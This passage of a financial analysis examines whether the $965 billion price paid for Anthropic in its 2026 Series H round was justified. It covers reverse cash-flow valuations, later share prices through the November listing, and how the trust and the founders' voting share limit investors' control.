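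Rolfes assumed that a mature Anthropic would keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow. At a 35% margin, $120 billion of free cash flow requires $343 billion of revenue, and at 30%, $135 billion requires $450 billion, hence his range of $345 billion to $450 billion for 2030 revenue. Reaching that range from $50 billion would require growth of 62% to 73% a year for four years. Rolfes notes that no software company has sustained such a pace at this scale.

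The answer depends heavily on the required return and the cash margin. The next table repeats the four-year calculation for a price of $965 billion, keeping terminal growth at 3%.

| Required return | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue at a 35% cash margin | At 30% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $99 billion | $283 billion | $330 billion | $494 billion |
| 12% | $137 billion | $390 billion | $456 billion | $683 billion |
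| 15% | $203 billion | $579 billion | $675 billion | $1,013 billion |

Lowering the required return from 12% to 10% cuts the necessary revenue by more than a quarter. The effect is this large because the calculation uses the rate twice, first to value the business in 2030 and then to discount that value to today.

The assumption that growth drops to 3% right after 2030 matters just as much. Rolfes calls it a conservative convention for a company that is still growing fast then. If free cash flow grew by 20% a year for three more years before slowing to 3%, Anthropic would need $92 billion of free cash flow in 2030 instead of $137 billion.

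His calculation also leaves out the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June. Subtracting that from the price lowers the cash flow needed in 2030 to $118 billion. But he also assumes that the business neither produces nor uses cash before 2030, and Anthropic may well have to spend much of its reserve on computing by then.

### A base case below the price

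Rolfes set out three scenarios.

| Scenario | Gross margin | Cash margin | Revenue in 2030 | Free cash flow in 2030 | Fair value | Against $965 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | 15% to 20% | $150 billion to $200 billion | $25 billion to $40 billion | $180 billion to $290 billion | 70% to 81% lower |
| Base | 40% to 50% | 30% to 35% | $250 billion to $350 billion | $75 billion to $120 billion | $550 billion to $875 billion | 9% to 43% lower |
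| Bull | 55% or more | 40% to 45% | $400 billion to $500 billion | $160 billion to $225 billion | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion | 21% to 70% higher |

The four-year sum is within 4% of each of these values. Even the top of the base case is below what investors paid. Rolfes rated Anthropic the best AI business then nearing a stock market listing but was neutral on the price, which he said did not mean he thought it was fair.

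He attached no probabilities to the scenarios. If each scenario is valued at the middle of its range, a buyer who ruled out the bear case would still have to give the bull case a 37% chance for $965 billion to be a fair price. A buyer who gave the bear case a 20% chance would have to give the bull case 51%.

These results depend on the 12% cost of equity, which Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, would probably consider too high. He used a 9.74% cost of capital (the blended return that shareholders and lenders require) in his October 2026 valuation of Anthropic. At that rate, Rolfes's base case would value Anthropic at between $767 billion and $1.23 trillion, a range that includes the price paid in May.

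NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* reports Damodaran's reply to readers who thought his rate too low. He estimated that American shares as a whole offered an expected return of 8.99% in October, so 12% or 15% made no sense for an average company. If investors really required 15%, shares would trade at about 7.5 times earnings, but the actual figure was closer to 20. This argument does not rule out 12% for Anthropic, which is much riskier than an average company.

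Damodaran argues more convincingly that the risk of failure should be estimated separately from the discount rate. He gave Anthropic a 10% chance of failing and losing half its value, which lowers the valuation by 5%. Raising the discount rate from 9.74% to 12% lowers the value in Rolfes's calculation by 31%. If failure still halved the company's value, its probability would have to be 62% to produce the same reduction. Few people who use 12% are likely to believe that, although they may want a higher return for other reasons, such as the difficulty of selling private shares.

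### The forecast for 2028

In August, Wang reported, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's finances, that the company projected 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion. Bankers and investors were applying revenue multiples to such forecasts. Looking two years ahead is unusual, but backers of the chip maker Cerebras had also cited 2028 revenue before its listing, and SpaceX's projections ran to 2029.

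The May valuation of $965 billion was only about five times the revenue Anthropic forecast for 2028. The forecast is also higher than the path Rolfes thought the price required, in which revenue grows 62% to 73% a year from $50 billion in mid-2026 and reaches $131 billion to $150 billion in 2028. If Anthropic met its forecast, its growth could then slow to 31% to 54% a year and revenue would still reach $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

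Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when the projection leaked, so it had a reason to forecast optimistically. But its previous long-range forecast, from late 2025, proved far too low. To meet the new one, Anthropic would have to roughly double its revenue in 2027 and again in 2028.

### The case that the price was fair or low

Most of the people who publicly defended the price owned Anthropic shares. Brad Gerstner, the founder of Altimeter, said in April that Anthropic's revenue run rate could reach as much as $100 billion by the end of the year (Malik, 2026, *Altimeter’s Brad Gerstner Says Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Could Triple In 2026*). The $900 billion valuation was nine times that projected run rate. Altimeter already owned Anthropic shares and was about to commit at least $2 billion more.

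His forecast has held up well so far. The run rate grew 14% in October to about $81 billion, and growth of 11% a month would take it to $100 billion by the end of December.

The day after the round closed, Gerstner's colleague Pauline Yang said on television that 20 times revenue was less than investors had paid in the previous round, the Series G, when Anthropic had revenue of around $9 billion (Podcast Digest, *CNBC Squawk on the Street with Pauline Yang*, 2026). That would put the Series G at 42 times revenue. But $9 billion was the run rate at the end of 2025, and Anthropic announced $14 billion on the day of the Series G. Using the $14 billion figure, the multiple fell from 27 to about 20, a much smaller drop than from 42.

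Yang also cited net revenue retention of more than 500%, and Anthropic later reported about 900%. Her comparison of a $47 billion run rate with about 3,000 employees is less useful. Rolfes put the number of employees at 5,000, and revenue per employee indicates little about Anthropic's profits because its largest cost is computing.

The Irish Times reported that the economist Noah Smith considered 20 times sales relatively conservative for a company growing at about 130% a quarter. That growth rate was accurate when he wrote, but it fell to 47% in the third quarter. Eric Ries, who advises Anthropic on governance, was more sceptical than its investors because he recalled struggling to interest people at a $5 billion valuation, and the same people later begged to buy at almost any price.

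The record of past companies gives some support to both sides. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, and both were far above that rate. No past company had grown as fast as Anthropic needed to, but past companies would also have been a poor guide to the growth it had already achieved.

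### Damodaran's longer forecast

Damodaran is harder to place on either side. In Damodaran (2026), *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, he read the S-1 for evidence that both bulls and bears could use, then valued the company on the path he thought most likely. Financial Express sets out his main assumptions:

- Revenue grows to about $1 trillion by 2036.
- Three-quarters of it comes from premium models with margins near 40%, and the rest from cheap models with margins of about 10%. The average is 32.5%, which he lowers to 27.5% to allow for regulation.
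- Each extra $3 of yearly revenue requires $1 of investment.

These assumptions, with the 9.74% cost of capital and the 10% chance of failure, gave a value of $1.475 trillion. His worst case, with revenue of $200 billion and margins of 10%, gave minus $373 billion, and his best case gave $4.04 trillion. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so a negative value means Anthropic could not pay its creditors in full.

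Damodaran later lowered his estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, because of higher computing costs and a greater drag from regulation. By then he was counting Anthropic's computing leases as nearly $500 billion of debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. He said it "terrifies" him that his estimate is so close to the $83 offer price, and that he would consider buying only at a discount.

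Investors in the May round paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for the split, 24% below his revised estimate. By his model, they got the discount he wanted. They also bought before the second- and third-quarter results that he could use, so they took risks that had partly passed by the time he made that estimate.

Rolfes and Damodaran differ more about how long Anthropic may take to grow than about how large it must become. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Says AI Has Reached Its ‘Bar Mitzvah Moment’* reports Damodaran's own reverse calculation, done in August. He found that a $2 trillion valuation required about $1.2 trillion of revenue within ten years, at a 30% operating margin and a 10% cost of capital. Proportionally, a $965 billion valuation would require roughly $580 billion in 2036. Rolfes's four-year figures, followed by 3% annual growth after 2030, give revenue of between $466 billion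 and $544 billion in 2036. But his path requires most of the growth by 2030, at more than 60% a year, while Damodaran's requires about 28% a year for ten years.

The finance academic Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects this kind of modelling altogether. He argues that nobody can say what the AI industry will look like in five years, so the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. He jokes that whether a model gives $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion probably depends on using a perpetual growth rate of 3% or 3.5%. In Rolfes's calculation, that change raises the value by only 6%, but the required return, the cash margin and the length of the growth period can each move it by a third or more. A reverse calculation partly avoids Phalippou's objection because it gives buyers a figure to judge instead of predicting revenue.

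### The case that the price was too high

Some critics thought the price excessive before the terms existed. In *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers*, published on 4 May, Brannon (2026) argued that the valuation assumed performance that even successful technology companies rarely achieve. He wrote that when investors notice a gap between assumed and likely performance after a listing, the price usually falls quickly.

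Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, made the case for betting against the AI listings in Chakravorti (2026), *The short seller’s argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*. His central claim was that the leading AI companies were building for the top 15% of the world market, meaning businesses with fast networks, skilled staff and large computing budgets. He argued that most of the money lay in unmet needs elsewhere, such as replacing banks' ageing software or assessing borrowers in emerging economies. In support, he argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were pushing down the price of using AI by an estimated 30% to 50% a year, which would limit the margins of every company that sells models.

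Revenue is price multiplied by usage, so the more Anthropic's prices fall, the more its usage has to grow. If prices held steady, usage would have to rise 6.9-fold to take revenue from $50 billion to $345 billion. If prices fell by 30% a year for four years, they would end at 24% of today's level, and usage would have to rise 29-fold. If they fell by 50% a year, usage would have to rise 110-fold. The cost of serving each request may fall too, which would protect margins but not revenue.

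Chakravorti also doubted that customers were getting their money's worth. Hours after Anthropic filed its draft prospectus, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that companies' complaints about the cost of AI were "fair criticism". Chakravorti cited a warning by the consultants Bain & Company that the industry needs $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on computing and will fall $800 billion short. That would leave industry revenue of about $1.2 trillion, and Anthropic would need 29% to 38% of it to be on Rolfes's path. A market leader could take that share, but it would leave little room for OpenAI, Google and cheap open models all to do well.

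ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* makes a similar argument against a $2 trillion listing. It describes a price war that had already begun. Google cut its AI Plus subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June and later temporarily halved the price of a new model for developers. Finance directors who saw no clear return could switch to models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, leaving the premium market too small for Anthropic to meet its 2028 forecast. ION Analytics did not treat this as the likely outcome, and it was arguing against a price twice as high as the one in May. If Anthropic missed the 2028 forecast by a third, it would still be close to the path that Rolfes required for a $965 billion valuation.

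Damodaran shares some of these doubts about the industry. In a later interview reported in finanzen.at's *Can Anthropic Reach $1 Trillion in Revenue in a Decade?* (2026), he compared $250 billion to $300 billion of revenue from AI products with the $4 trillion to $5 trillion going into infrastructure. He expected Anthropic and OpenAI to face "reality checks" in 2027 and probably fall short.

### What later figures have tested

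In June Rolfes set out the results that would make him more or less positive about Anthropic. Most of them were known by the time of the company's stock market listing. The outcomes come from the company's filings and earlier calculations based on them, except for the founders' voting control, which Asianet Newsable reports.

| Measure | Good sign | Bad sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Above 45% | Below 35% | By his method, 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third |
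| Revenue from Amazon and Google | Below 15% | Above 30% | Below 20% |
| Profit under standard accounting | At least one profitable quarter | None given | Operating profit in the second quarter, but a net loss in every quarter |
| Free cash flow | None given | Not positive until after 2029 | Positive in the first half of 2026 |
| Run rate at listing | Above $65 billion | Below $55 billion | About $81 billion at the end of October |
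| Voting control | Clean conversion to a public benefit corporation | Founders control the votes | Founders control the votes |

The financial results were mostly better than Rolfes thought the price required, so the case for the May price was stronger in November than when investors agreed to it. Free cash flow was already 21% of revenue in the first half, or about 15% without the interest on Anthropic's cash. The margin is the least settled of these results. It was 42% in the third quarter, just above the 40% Rolfes thought necessary, after Anthropic had bought expensive short-term computing.

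Price competition has had a measurable but small effect. Anthropic's price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about 3%. Damodaran also attributed part of the quarter's slowdown to businesses moving to cheaper open models, a switch the critics had predicted. Anthropic has not disclosed how much revenue it lost to those models.

The largest disagreement is about growth up to 2030, and only the first few months of results are available. Rolfes's path requires growth of 13% to 15% a quarter. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. From October's run rate, it could slow to between 48% and 59% a year and still reach the path's 2030 level. But if quarterly growth fell by two-thirds again, it would be about 15%, just enough to stay on the path.

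## What buyers paid for the shares before and after the deal

Valuation models depend on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn. The prices people paid for Anthropic shares give a separate check on the May deal. People bought shares shortly before the deal, in the months after it and, from November, every trading day on Nasdaq. The table lists those prices, adjusted for the 10-for-1 split in September. The figures up to October come from Protos. The two October figures are estimates by the data providers Nasdaq Private Market and Notice, so they may not match any actual sale.

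| Date in 2026 | Sale or estimate | Price per share | Compared with Series H |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Tender offer | $25.91 | 56% lower |
| 28 May | Series H | $58.90 | |
| After 30 June | Board valuation, share awards | About $64 | 8% higher |
| 30 September | Board valuation, donated shares | $71.43 | 21% higher |
| 9 October | Nasdaq Private Market estimate | $85.10 | 44% higher |
| Late October | Notice estimate | $90.80 | 54% higher |
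| 18 November | Offer price in the listing | $83.00 | 41% higher |
| 19 November | First trade on Nasdaq | $111.50 | 89% higher |
| 19 November | First day's close | $97.17 | 65% higher |
| Late November | Lowest price so far | $73.85 | 25% higher |
| 4 December | Last trade reported | $126.00 | 114% higher |

The $2 billion minimum for each lead investor bought about 34 million shares at the Series H price. Those shares were worth $2.8 billion at the offer price and $3.3 billion at the first day's closing price. The Nasdaq 100 fell about 7% in the six months before the listing, according to the Financial Times report in The Irish Times, so a rising market does not explain the gain.

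Much of that gain was still unrealized in early December. Lock-up agreements restrict sales by existing shareholders for a time after a listing, and Anthropic's agreements lift those restrictions in stages. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* gives 15 December as the expected date of the next release.

### The tender offer and the board's valuations

In a tender offer, a private company arranges for employees and other holders to sell shares at a set price. Anthropic's April offer used the Series G price of $25.91. The sellers included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. Shares sold for $1 million in that offer were worth $2.27 million at the Series H price a few weeks later, and $3.75 million at the first close on Nasdaq.

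The tender price is a poor guide to what the shares were worth in April. Anthropic was resisting offers that month at more than twice the Series G valuation, so outside investors would have paid more than $25.91. Employees had few other approved ways to sell, and people also sell shares for reasons unrelated to the price, such as buying a house or spreading their risk.

The board later valued the shares without a sale, because a company that pays employees in shares has to record their value as an expense. After 30 June the board approved about 91 million restricted stock units, which become shares if the employee stays long enough, and valued them at $5.8 billion, or roughly $64 each.

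Protos derived the September figure from the third quarter's $2 billion donation-matching charge. Employees gave shares to charity in August, and in October the company matched them with about 28 million non-voting shares of its own. Dividing $2 billion by 28 million gives $71.43 a share. Both numbers are rounded, so Protos puts the range at about $69.50 to $73.35.

The board knew the accounts better than any outside buyer, and it thought the shares had gained value since May. Its figures were probably low. The S-1 mentions a discount for shares that are hard to sell, and a lower valuation also means a smaller expense. The November offer price was 16% above the September valuation.

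### Secondary trading

In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares and the company receives no money. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* on 10 July that Anthropic's shares were trading at prices that implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, up from $1 trillion about three months earlier. OpenAI's shares implied a valuation of $908 billion.

In April, outsiders were paying about 2.6 times the valuation at which Anthropic's employees sold in the tender offer. A gap that wide could last only because the two groups could not trade freely with each other.

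The implied valuation rose by only 20% over three months, while Anthropic's revenue run rate roughly doubled, from $30 billion to about $65 billion. Brokers described almost no sellers, and this scarcity surely helped raise the price, but the revenue growth contradicts Dina's conclusion that no new revenue justified the increase.

Prices in such a thin market show what the keenest buyers will pay for a small number of shares, not what the whole company or even a large block would sell for. Pessimists have little influence on these prices because it is very hard to bet against a private company's shares. Holders who lack permission to sell may also be mistaken for holders who expect the price to rise.

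Still, the quotes were not far off. The $1 trillion valuation in April was within 4% of the valuation professional investors accepted in May. Nasdaq Private Market's October estimate was within 3% of the offer price, and Notice's was 9% above it. Secondary buyers could read leaked news about the funding round, though, so the quotes may partly have reflected it.

### Resale vehicles and shares that might not exist

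Many small buyers could not buy shares directly, so they bought into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to hold a single investment. Some SPVs held no Anthropic shares, only an agreement with an approved shareholder, such as a forward contract, in which the shareholder takes money now and promises to hand over shares later. A buyer in one of these SPVs depends on its manager, on the shareholder keeping the promise and on Anthropic recognising the transfer.

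One vehicle can also invest through another, and each may charge a fee, which OnlyCFO describes as fees on top of fees. Suppose shares cost $73 and a buyer puts $100,000 into a vehicle that keeps 5% and invests the rest through a second vehicle that also keeps 5%. Only $90,250 goes toward shares, so the buyer really pays almost $81 for each one.

Anthropic (2026) had been warning about such sales since 11 February. Under its notice, any transfer of shares, or of an interest in shares, is void without board approval, and SPVs cannot hold the stock at all. Anthropic also tells readers to assume that any indirect offer is invalid. A version from May named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge Global. Both told Axios that they only handled transfers the issuer had approved (*Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*, 2026).

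Quartz (2026) reported that Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name from the notice and added a warning to its own Anthropic page. By October the notice listed only one firm, Unicorns Exchange. In May, Anthropic had written that anyone selling its shares to the general public was probably either committing fraud or offering something that might be worthless. In the later version, it dropped the mention of fraud from that sentence and added that removing a firm from the list does not mean Anthropic approves of it.

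Axios doubted that Anthropic would enforce the ban widely, because the legal work could delay its listing just to remove some very small investors. Private agreements with approved shareholders are also almost impossible for a company to detect. And under Delaware law, a company needs a shareholder's consent to restrict shares they already hold. Some vehicles apparently had a better claim than the notice suggests. OnlyCFO reports that many bought Anthropic shares in the bankruptcy sales of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

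Buyers often did not find out which kind of vehicle they were dealing with. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *'A pressure cooker ready to explode'* that people were willing to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to a broker without checking that the shares were real. Nobody knows how many of these purchases were fraudulent. They are evidence of how badly people wanted the shares, but the prices are very weak evidence of Anthropic's value because the buyers did not check what they were buying.

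The practice continued up to the listing. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that some investors were offering others part of their expected share allocation for a fee, while holders of older shares were marketing theirs through SPVs.

### The November listing

Prospective buyers lowered their valuations of Anthropic before it set a price. In early October they thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. After a briefing on its finances they lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November some considered $1.1 trillion. If the $1.1 trillion was a fully diluted valuation, it meant about $61 a share, still slightly more than Series H investors had paid.

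On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Eight days later it sold 980 million shares at $83, including 23.6 million from its seven co-founders. The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed.

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement at the same price. They had committed a fixed sum in dollars before anyone knew the price, so their purchases are not evidence that $83 was the right price. Most of them also earn money by supplying Anthropic.

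Mascarenhas and Lipschultz put demand at nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. Inflated orders probably exaggerated that figure, as in May, but The Irish Times reported that around half of the institutions that applied received no shares.

Some of the largest orders came from existing shareholders. Brad Gerstner said in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) that Altimeter had asked for $5 billion of shares, the largest request in its history. The order was a stronger sign of confidence than his public praise of the company, since Altimeter was offering to pay 41% more than in May.

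Funds that track a share index have to buy the shares that enter it, whatever the price. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

### Why $965 billion and $1.3 trillion are not comparable

News reports put Anthropic's value at the close of the first day at $1.3 trillion, about 35% more than the $965 billion of May. The share price had risen 65%. The percentages differ because the two valuations include different shares.

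The $965 billion valuation used the fully diluted count, about 16.4 billion shares after the split. The $1.3 trillion figure includes only the roughly 13.2 billion outstanding shares, which are those somebody already held. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) lists what makes up the difference between the two counts after the IPO.

| | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $97.17 |
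|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 13.20 billion | $1,096 billion | $1,283 billion |
| Employee options | 1.77 billion | $147 billion | $172 billion |
| Unvested stock units | 1.07 billion | $89 billion | $104 billion |
| Reserved for future awards | 2.05 billion | $170 billion | $199 billion |
| Fully diluted | 18.09 billion | $1,501 billion | $1,758 billion |

Freedom Bunker is a repost site and a weak source, but its totals agree with those from better sources. Bloomberg put the fully diluted valuation at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close. Freedom Bunker's share count is also consistent with the count from May. May's 16.4 billion shares plus the 1.27 billion new shares that Anthropic first sold in the offering and placement make 17.7 billion, and awards to employees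 since May could account for most of the rest.

The fully diluted count is debatable. It includes 2.05 billion shares reserved for awards that nobody has received yet, but it has no separate line for Amazon's convertible notes, which can become 1.84 billion shares. Most of those shares cannot already be among the outstanding shares, because converting the notes would raise Amazon's stake from 14.7% to 23.8%. Removing the reserved shares and adding the notes hardly changes the total, which becomes 17.9 billion.

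The share price rose 65% between the Series H in May and the first close, which is the useful figure for anyone who bought in that round. The fully diluted valuation rose 82%, from $965 billion to $1.76 trillion, because there were also about 10% more shares. Counting only outstanding shares at both dates, the valuation rose from around $700 billion to $1.28 trillion, assuming that the number outstanding before the offering had barely changed since May.

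The same confusion made the price range look disappointing on 10 November. The top of the range, $78 a share, was 32% above the Series H price. Observer's comparison implied a rise of only 6%, because it set the May valuation beside $1.02 trillion, the value of the outstanding shares at $78. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion in that day's headlines, all from the same filing.

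### A forecast from April

On 8 April, before investors made the offers that led to the Series H, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated what Anthropic would be worth at the end of its first day on the stock market. Its *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) gave a median of $643 billion, a 10% chance of less than about $330 billion and a 10% chance of more than $1.04 trillion. The actual value, counting outstanding shares, was $1.28 trillion.

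FutureSearch had raised its median from $560 billion a week earlier, after Anthropic announced that its revenue run rate had grown from $19 billion to $30 billion. FutureSearch multiplied revenue by a little over 20, in line with the Series G valuation, and acknowledged that its growth estimate relied on how companies had grown in the past.

That growth estimate was the main mistake. By the end of October the run rate was $81 billion, far more than FutureSearch had expected. Anthropic's fully diluted value at the first close in November was 22 times that run rate, close to the multiple FutureSearch had used.

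One result outside an 80% range does not discredit a forecaster, since one in five should fall outside. FutureSearch's April forecast is still a useful record of what a careful outsider thought possible just before the deal, when a $900 billion valuation was near the top of the plausible range. In June, knowing the Series H price and a $47 billion run rate, FutureSearch raised its median to $1.10 trillion, and the outcome was 16% above that.

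### The first two weeks of trading

On the first day, the price peaked at $115 and investors traded $86 billion of shares. At around $100 each, that is about 860 million shares, nearly as many as Anthropic and its founders had just sold.

On 24 November the price fell below the $83 offer price, and then to a low of $73.85. When a new share falls below its offer price, the banks can cover their extra sales by buying shares in the market, which supports the price. Here they had no reason to do so, because they had already taken the 147 million extra shares from Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* notes that SpaceX took about a month to fall below its offer price and that Facebook did so on its second trading day in 2012, so an early fall is a poor guide to a share's long-term performance.

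The price then recovered. *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (finanzen.at, 2026) links the recovery to Nvidia reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after a short absence that had hurt AI shares generally. On 30 November Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* mentions the index company MSCI's decision to include the shares and an analyst's estimate that the run rate could approach $89.1 billion by December. Anthropic's shares were trading at $126 by 4 December.

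The price had risen 71% from its low in less than two weeks, though Anthropic had published no new accounts in that time. Roberts, in *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*, had already noted that the company's value moved between $2 trillion and $1.5 trillion in the first two days with no news to justify it. Only about 6% of the company was on sale in the offering, so a fairly small number of eager or nervous traders can move the price of the rest.

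### What the higher price proves

Investors in the May round paid less than others did soon afterward. Even at the lowest price since then, their shares were worth 25% more than they had paid. Part of the rise was a response to good results that came in after they invested.

Investors could have paid too much for the risk they took and still made money. If the bear case in PitchBook's model, a loss of 70% or more, had been 20% likely in May, they would have had an 80% chance of avoiding it.

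A higher share price also isn't evidence that the expected profits will come. Someone who pays $126 is forecasting the same distant profits as someone who paid $58.90, and professional forecasts differ widely. In the two weeks after the listing, analysts' price targets ranged from $90 at HSBC to $300 at Arete Research. Roberts quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which analysts did not expect Anthropic to make a profit under standard accounting rules until 2029.

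If anything, the rise makes the forecast harder to meet. At $126 a share, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was about $2.3 trillion. Justifying that valuation would require more than $320 billion of free cash flow in 2030, by the same method that gave $137 billion for the May price. Investors from the May round can profit even if Anthropic never generates that much cash, as long as they sell while other people still expect it to.

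## What the deal meant for control of Anthropic and for safety

The Series H made its investors much richer on paper, but it gave them little say over how Anthropic develops AI. Some limits on their power were already in place when they invested, and the founders gained more control when the company went public.

| Arrangement | In force in May 2026? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit duty | Yes | Directors may put the company's mission ahead of profit |
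| Trust-appointed board majority | Yes, since April | Investors cannot elect most of the directors |
| Non-voting shares | Yes | Amazon's preferred shares carry no votes |
| Founders' Class F share | No, issued at the listing | Founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters |
| Employees' Class E shares | No, authorised at the listing | Employees vote on a few matters |

### The duty to balance profit and purpose

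As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct materially affects and the purpose in its charter, which is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. An investor therefore could not win a lawsuit just by proving that Anthropic had delayed a profitable model for safety reasons.

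In practice, the duty allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but almost never compels them to. Only shareholders can sue over it. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets* gives the threshold as 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, but under the Delaware statute the $2 million option exists only for listed companies. In May, before the listing, an investor needed 2% of the outstanding shares, and the $2 billion minimum for each lead investor bought only about 0.2%. Since the listing, anyone with $2 million of shares can sue, but Delaware law accepts any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

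### The trust and how to overrule it

Anthropic did not think this legal form was enough. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives to strike the right balance. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold Class T shares, which have no economic value but let them elect and remove a majority of the board.

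The trust gained this power in stages. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board, in a statement quoted by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. Anthropic asked investors for bids about two weeks later, so those who bought in May knew they could not take control of the board.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to elect directors willing to do so. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days, worried investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust,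 thought it could happen, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

Shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. The trust's designers call this a "failsafe" in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, quotes the thresholds in the charter. From November 2025, a change needed the support of either:

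- 85% of all votes, leaving out the trust's own; or
- 75% of the founders' voting ordinary shares, half of the Series A preferred shares, and 75% of the votes of the other preferred shares.

Three-quarters of the directors also had to agree. The trust had appointed a majority of them, so weakening the trust would have required votes from some of its own appointees.

If these terms still applied in May, the new investors, with between 6% and 7% of the company, had no realistic chance of overruling the trust by themselves. The founders held roughly 14% of the outstanding shares, and a higher percentage of the votes because partners such as Amazon had no votes. The founders could probably block the 85% route, and the other route also needed their support. A separate agreement with the trustees might have offered an easier way to overrule the trust, but outsiders could not read it until Anthropic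 filed it with the S-1.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, nevertheless thinks the power to end the trust matters. In *Harvard Law*, a Fortune article by Gioino (2026), he says trustees will hold back from plans that investors strongly oppose because they do not want to lose their positions. He cites Ben & Jerry's as a warning. Its independent directors clashed with its owner, Unilever, over sales in Israel, and Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there, against the directors' wishes. Fried prefers Anthropic's design because investors can remove the trustees, though he acknowledges that it is untested. The charter's thresholds suggest that the founders had more control over this power than the investors did, so the article's headline, which describes a safety mission that Wall Street can veto, overstates the investors' control.

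### The founders' share

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes in May. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reported a plan to give them extra votes before an IPO. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company at the time.

At the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders own. The founders decide by majority how to use it, with one vote each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders and the trust together choose the whole board. Investors who held every ordinary voting share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. They could not push through a takeover even if it paid them more than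 the market price, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

To create such a share, a Delaware company has to amend its charter, which normally requires approval from the board and a majority of shareholders' votes. Trust-appointed directors held most of the board seats, so at least one of them must have supported the founders' new power. Investors may have accepted it because founder control is common at technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds about 60% of the votes at Meta.

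The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders do so with employees' support, which would mean that the outside investors who were part of the arrangement in May no longer have a decisive role. Rijo reports that employees vote through Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a rival.

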